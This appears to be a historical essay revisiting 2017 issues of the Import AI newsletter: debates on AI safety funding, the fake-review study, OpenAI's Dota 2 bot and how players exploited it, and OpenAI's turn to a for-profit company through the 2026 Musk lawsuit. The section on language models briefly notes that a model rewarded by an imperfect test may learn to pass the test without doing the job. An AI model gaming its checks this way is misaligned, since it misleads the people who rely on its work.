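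Hanson's advice to wait assumes that money can buy research quickly once the danger is visible. He thought total resources mattered more than time, and wanted only a few people to keep watch. Critics replied that some problems need a few unusually able people and a long sequence of ideas, and that fifty average physicists would not have replaced Einstein. If safe systems are also slower or more expensive to build, unsafe ones will reach the market first.

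Even a modest chance of a hard takeoff could justify early work, because nobody could try again after one and later funding would come too late. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on a hard takeoff being very unlikely, not just less likely than not.

Events since 2017 partly support his view. No small team has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, the leading AI companies remain close together, and much of today's safety research studies real systems in ways that nobody could have planned in 2017. But the same issue of the newsletter includes an example of early safety work that proved useful without a hard takeoff. Clark announced free software that trains programs using people's judgements of which behaviour they prefer, a method that OpenAI and DeepMind safety researchers had published that June. Five years later, OpenAI used a later version of the method to make ChatGPT follow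 instructions.

Hanson did not change his mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he again said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into the problem. Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, complained that no one in the debate had engaged with him for years.

### Grants, fake reviews and forecasts

Spending on safety in 2017 was tiny. No. 52 reported a four-year grant of $2.4 million to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms from the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The same issue reported a $410 million investment in SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, about 170 times as much. Clark explained that the grant was small because professors Yoshua Bengio, Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup thought it was about as much as they could spend well. This partly supports the critics'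 point that money can't quickly produce researchers. In September Pineau took charge of Facebook's new Montreal laboratory, so Facebook was hiring from the small group of people paid to study safety, even though Zuckerberg had dismissed the doomsday talk.

MIRI had received $1.01 million from an anonymous donor who had made money on the cryptocurrency Ethereum. "More of this weird future please!" Clark wrote in no. 50. No. 57 pointed readers to an assessment of MIRI's research by Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. MIRI was looking for mathematical principles that would let people trust an advanced system's reasoning, even if the system improved itself. Clark contrasted this with training systems to imitate what people do and approve of, which may be harder to interpret, and said the field had no satisfying answer about which approach to prefer. He didn't mention that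 Dewey thought MIRI's approach looked less promising. The companies building large models have since relied almost entirely on training, and MIRI has moved from technical research to campaigning and policy.

The University of Chicago study of fake reviews, in no. 58, concerned a danger that didn't require superintelligence. The researchers trained a network on 4.1 million reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate restaurants and other businesses. Networks of the time wrote long texts badly, but this mattered less for reviews, which are short and stick to one subject. The researchers also proposed a detector based on individual characters, which appeared in slightly different proportions in machine-written and human text. An attacker could respond with a larger network, but it would cost more.

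Clark concluded that people would use off-the-shelf AI maliciously and that researchers needed to be more aware of this. He was right, and he acted on it by co-writing a long report on malicious uses of AI, published in February 2018. A year later OpenAI, where he was policy director, at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The US Federal Trade Commission banned fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, in August 2024, seven years after Clark's warning and well after the harm had occurred.

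Import AI no. 59 summarised an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks on why people predict AI badly. He argued that they mistake an impressive first application for the start of a boom, when engineers usually need years to find the important uses. They also assume that progress will continue exponentially because computer chips improved that way for about fifty years, although few other technologies have. Brooks thought that new work in AI and robotics takes far longer to spread than even insiders expect, and gave self-driving cars as an example. Clark added that he had heard from the consultancy McKinsey that going from the laboratory to wide use takes 8 to 18 years.

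Brooks was right about cars but wrong about software that needs no new machinery. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, with most of its expansion to other cities coming later. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and less than six years later, in early 2023, ChatGPT had around 100 million users.

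### Musk and Zuckerberg since

Both men now run companies that are trying to build superintelligence. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. He has still supported regulation at least some of the time. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass a bill requiring safety precautions from developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In interviews in early 2025 he put the chance of a good outcome at about 80%. When xAI launched Grok 4 that July, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year.

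Zuckerberg's view of the size of the danger has changed more. In an open letter of July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and would raise "novel safety concerns", and that his company, now called Meta, would have to be careful about which models it released openly. He was still optimistic about the results and wanted everyone to have a "personal superintelligence". He has not adopted Musk's view of regulation. That same month Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it went beyond the law and would hold back development in Europe. In January 2026 Zuckerberg said he was looking forward to advancing personal superintelligence that year, and Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion, mostly on data centres and other equipment for this work.

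## August 2017: OpenAI's Dota 2 bot and the case for compute

On 11 August 2017 a program, or bot, from OpenAI beat the Ukrainian professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin 2–0 in a best-of-three match of the video game Dota 2. They played on the main stage of The International, the game's world championship, in Seattle. Dendi had won the championship with his team in 2011. Synced (2018) reported that the first game lasted less than ten minutes.

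### The match and the games before it

In the full game, two teams of five fight on a map with three lanes between their bases. Each player controls one "hero", chosen from about a hundred, and sees only what is near their own team. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes in waves, past defensive towers. A player who lands the killing blow on an enemy creep, called a "last hit", earns gold to spend on items. A game takes about 45 minutes.

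In 1v1 mid, two players fight over the middle lane, and the first to kill the other twice or destroy a tower wins. Some tournaments include this format, so OpenAI did not invent it to make the game easier for its bot. But it leaves out teamwork and most long-term strategy. In these matches, both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend, whose main attack is a spell called a raze.

Dendi was a crowd favourite but not the strongest opponent the bot faced. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), posted on 16 August, also gives the results of that week's private matches. The ratings below come from Dota's matchmaking system, in which 99.99% of players are rated under 7,500.

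| August 2017 | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Bot's wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Blitz (former professional) | 6,200 | 3–0 |
| 7 | Pajkatt | 8,500 | 2–1 |
| 7 | CC&C | 8,900 | 3–0 |
| 9 | Arteezy | 10,000 | 10–0 |
| 10 | Sumail | 8,300 | 6–0 |
| 10 | Sumail, against the bot of 9 August | 8,300 | 1–2 |
| 11 | Dendi | 7,300 | 2–0 |

The bot won 27 of these 30 games. On the night of the Dendi match, OpenAI announced in *Dota 2* (2017) that the bot had been "undefeated" against many top professionals that week. This is true only if we count whole matches rather than single games, and leave out Sumail's win over the older version. Guinness World Records' *First computer to beat a Dota 2 world champion* dates the feat to 10 August, when the bot beat Sumail, who was also a former champion, and says the same version beat Dendi a day later. According to OpenAI, Dendi faced a newer version,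 which won 60% of its games against the 10 August version.

### How OpenAI trained it

The bot learned by self-play. It did not imitate recorded human games or search ahead through possible moves, both of which AlphaGo had done.

The bot read the game through Dota's programming interface for bots instead of looking at the screen. The interface supplied facts about the heroes, the creeps, the nearby terrain and the courier that carries items, which OpenAI meant to match what a human player can see. The bot moved, attacked and used items through the same interface, about as often as a person would. OpenAI rewarded it for winning and for simpler things such as health and last hits. A bot that is just starting to learn may play for minutes before it wins or loses, but it gets or misses a last hit every few seconds.

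OpenAI's staff made some of the choices themselves. They listed a few dozen sets of items the bot could buy and picked one for the matches. They separately trained the opening "creep block", in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, because this happens before the opponent appears. The newest bot was losing a lot of health in the first wave because it had learned to bait copies of itself into attacking. On the Wednesday of the tournament, the team had to combine two versions, using Monday's bot for the first wave and the newest one after that. They finished this work twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived.

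OpenAI described this as small amounts of "coaching". The engineering took more work. For example, Dota would not start on a cloud computer without a monitor, so the team configured the machines to act as if they had one. The team also wrote a conventional bot by hand for comparison, which got 70 last hits in ten minutes on an empty lane. The trained bot got about 97, and the theoretical maximum was 101.

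In early June the trained bot beat a tester rated 1,500, a level that 85% of players reach. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional rated 7,500, and a month later it was beating professionals.

OpenAI charted this progress with TrueSkill, a rating system that works much like the Elo ratings used in chess. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the higher-rated player's chance of winning is roughly

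P = Φ(*d* / (β√2))

where β measures how much a player's performance varies between games, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the number in brackets. The usual value of β is about 4.17, which makes β√2 about 5.9. OpenAI reported that its changes between the Arteezy and Sumail matches added three points. Since 3 ÷ 5.9 is 0.51, and Φ(0.51) is 0.69, the newer bot should have beaten the older one in about 69% of games, if OpenAI used the usual value. Sumail's own results suggest a bigger jump, but he played only nine games.

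The line on the chart was nearly straight, and OpenAI concluded from this that the bot had improved exponentially. That is fair in one sense, because each equal step in rating multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by roughly the same factor. But the ratings came from games between bots, so they could not be used to predict how the bot would do against a person who played strangely.

### How people beat it

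Pajkatt won his game on 7 August after making an unusual early purchase, a magic wand, which gains charges when an enemy casts spells nearby and converts them into health. He let the bot attack, healed himself and won the fight. The bot had never trained against an early wand. OpenAI added the purchase to its list, and by Thursday, as Sumail pointed out, the bot was casting razes from where its opponent couldn't see them. Such spells don't charge a wand, which OpenAI's team hadn't known.

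OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try anything they liked. Three tactics worked.

- A player could repeatedly lure the bot's newly arrived creeps into a chase around the map. Eventually dozens of them were following the player, and the bot's undefended tower fell.
- Two cheap items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made a player much faster than the bot at the start. That gave the player a quick first kill and a lead to exploit for the second.
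- Several very good players killed the bot at once by landing three to five razes in quick succession.

OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had expected some of this. In emails published by OpenAI (2024), he told Musk on 12 July that people could exploit the bot by "playing weirdly", and that each day of training made this harder. A month earlier he had written that self-play gives programs exactly the right level of challenge and pushes them to become more intelligent "without bound". The weakness in this argument is that copies of a bot share its habits, so a bot that never buys a wand gets no practice against opponents who do.

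### Musk's claims and Irpan's doubts

Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was the first to beat the world's best players in competitive e-sports, and that the game was "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go", as Morris (2017) reported. The comparison is reasonable for the full game, which OpenAI had not yet attempted. The 1v1 mid format is harder than Go in some ways, since it has hidden information and is played in real time, but it needs much less long-term planning.

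GeekWire (2017) reported that Musk also thanked Microsoft for its cloud computers and said the project had required "massive processing power". According to court papers from Musk's lawyers, quoted in PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, he had personally called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to ask for more discounted compute. When Nadella congratulated him, Musk promised to make sure people knew about Microsoft's help.

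The same evening, Musk tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", which had just threatened a missile strike on Guam. He attached a picture with the words "In the end the machines will win" (Segarra 2017, *Elon Musk*). He did not say that the Dota bot was dangerous, and it would have been poor evidence for his warning, because visitors could beat it by luring its creeps away.

Alex Irpan, who worked on machine learning at Google, gave a more careful assessment in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*. He thought the result was awesome but only "maybe" a step forward for the field. He argued that a game-playing program is impressive as research if its makers needed new techniques and put in little knowledge of the game. OpenAI had published almost no details, so he guessed at them. The bot probably knew only one hero, so one network could play both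 sides. It probably read exact positions and health from the programming interface, and such precision matters more than speed in 1v1. He also expected the reward to include partial credit for things like gold or health, a common way of building in human knowledge. If so, OpenAI had probably applied a standard algorithm with a lot of hard work, and the real test would be the long-term strategy of the full game.

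OpenAI's second post confirmed the interface and the partial rewards five days later. But Irpan wrongly predicted that current methods could not solve Dota 2 and that researchers would need new ideas.

### Clark's coverage

In *Issue 55*, Clark gave the win one sentence in the section for OpenAI's news. He wrote that the bot had trained "predominantly via self-play", which was more accurate than his employer's announcement that it had learned "from scratch by self-play". He gave much more space to collections of StarCraft games from Facebook and DeepMind.

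A week later, in no. 56, Clark explained why he thought the result mattered. With a large amount of compute and a small amount of human effort, mainly on building the infrastructure and connecting the program to its environment, self-play can quickly take a program from below human skill to above it "within certain narrow domains". He called it "a taste of things to come". He linked to the post that listed the lost games and the exploits but mentioned neither. "Small" understates the effort, since the project had been collecting recordings of games since the previous November. His point holds better if it is about knowledge of the game, because OpenAI's staff taught the bot very little about how to play.

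In no. 57 he went further and argued that computers were "much more strategic" than data for AI development, especially for research that needs complex simulated environments. He quoted the investor Bill Joy, who compared a very big computer to a time warp because it lets people do now what will be affordable in perhaps a decade. But Clark had just reported that researchers in Edinburgh could search for good network designs on as little as one graphics processor, where earlier methods could need 800, with only slightly lower accuracy. Better ideas can therefore replace some compute, at least for a while.

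### The full game

OpenAI first planned to teach its five-player team partly by imitation, and by August 2017 it had downloaded 5.8 million recordings of expert games, but it turned out not to need them. OpenAI Five, the team of five neural networks it announced in June 2018, learned by self-play on 256 graphics processors and 128,000 processor cores, playing 180 years' worth of games every day. At 45 minutes each, the recordings come to about 500 years of play, and OpenAI Five played that much in less than three days. For games, this strongly supports Clark's view that compute matters more than data.

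In an email to Musk in April 2018, also quoted by PC Gamer, the investor Shivon Zilis wrote that the speed of improvement was apparently making some OpenAI staff worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. Irpan (2018) had changed his mind too. He saw no sign that the learning had reached a plateau and gave OpenAI about a 50% chance of beating a professional team at that August's International. OpenAI Five beat a group of strong players, mostly former professionals, by two games to one. It lost the third game after spectators chose a bad set of heroes for it. At The International itself, it lost to the professional team paiN Gaming and then to a team of Chinese veterans.

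On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sutskever, Tang and colleagues, 2019) reported that OpenAI had trained it for ten months on batches of about two million game frames every two seconds. The training used existing reinforcement learning techniques on a much larger scale, so Irpan's new ideas had not been necessary. The teams could choose from only 17 heroes, although Sam Altman, another OpenAI co-founder, had told Musk in December 2018 that the final contest would be on an unrestricted game.

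### Language models and assistants

Language models are a harder test of Clark's view because they first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so developers need text as well as compute. Judging by spending, compute still seems to be the scarcer of the two. Anthropic's book settlement is about a hundredth of what Meta plans to spend in 2026, mostly on data centres.

Reinforcement learning has since become a large part of how companies train these models, and Clark's formula from no. 56 fits it well. DeepSeek's paper on R1 is the best-known public account. DeepSeek gave a model problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones. This raised one version's accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. By 2026 developers were using similar methods for longer jobs, such as repairing software, where automatic tests can check the work. People build the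 tasks and the checks, and the model improves by making a great many attempts.

This kind of training is only partly like self-play. The Dota bot started from scratch, while a language model has already been trained on much of what people have written. In self-play the opponent also gets harder to beat as the program improves, but mathematics problems stay the same, so someone has to supply new ones once a model can reliably solve a set. And Dota defines winning exactly, whereas most human work has no exact definition of success. If the test used to reward a model is imperfect, the model may learn to pass the test without doing the job.

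Clark made a broader forecast in no. 60 after reading about MILABOT, a chatbot that researchers in Montreal entered in an Amazon competition. It combined 22 programs and used reinforcement learning to choose which one's reply to give. Clark concluded that full assistants, able to talk about anything, were "a few (single digit) years away from being broad and un-brittle".

Nine years after that issue was September 2026. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, already met the "broad" half of the forecast. Whether AI systems became "un-brittle" is more debatable. By late 2026 they could often finish a day's worth of software work unaided, but they still made odd mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Clark was more accurate about the timing than the design. He liked MILABOT's patchwork of programs, whereas the assistants that succeeded mostly rely on one large network.

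### "This is the triggering event"

At 9:17 on the night of the Dendi match, Musk emailed OpenAI's other leaders: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." The next step was to set up a for-profit company.

OpenAI released the emails during a lawsuit with Musk, and it chose which ones to publish and what to black out. They show that the talks began at least a month before the win. The company had already learned from Dota how much compute it would need. In June Sutskever told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within two months. In July he estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost under $10 billion.

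On 13 July co-founder Greg Brockman reported after a meeting that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. Eight days later Musk forwarded a *New York Times* article about China's AI plan, commenting that it was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed a for-profit from 2018, followed at some point by a government project. The idea therefore predated the Dota win, though the win seems to have persuaded Musk that it was time to act on it.

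The negotiations lasted about six weeks. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the chief executive's job and initial control of the board, which he said would "change quickly" as new members joined. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the terms could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and asked to meet that day. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and discussions were over. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, from January 2026, says the talks ended when the company refused him full control. Control was the point of disagreement, but Musk ended the talks while the others were still asking to continue. He resigned as co-chairman in February 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the non-profit in March 2019.

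Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule for OpenAI without a trial (FindLaw, *Musk v. Altman*). At the trial in Oakland in May 2026, Brockman testified that Musk had supported a for-profit, especially after the Dota win (Miller, 2026). Musk didn't deny supporting one, but he testified that he objected to Altman and Brockman "stealing the charity" by letting the for-profit overshadow it and enriching themselves (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026).

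The jury did not rule on that because its nine members found unanimously on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gave the time limit as three years. Musk said the allegations had been proven except for their date, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.
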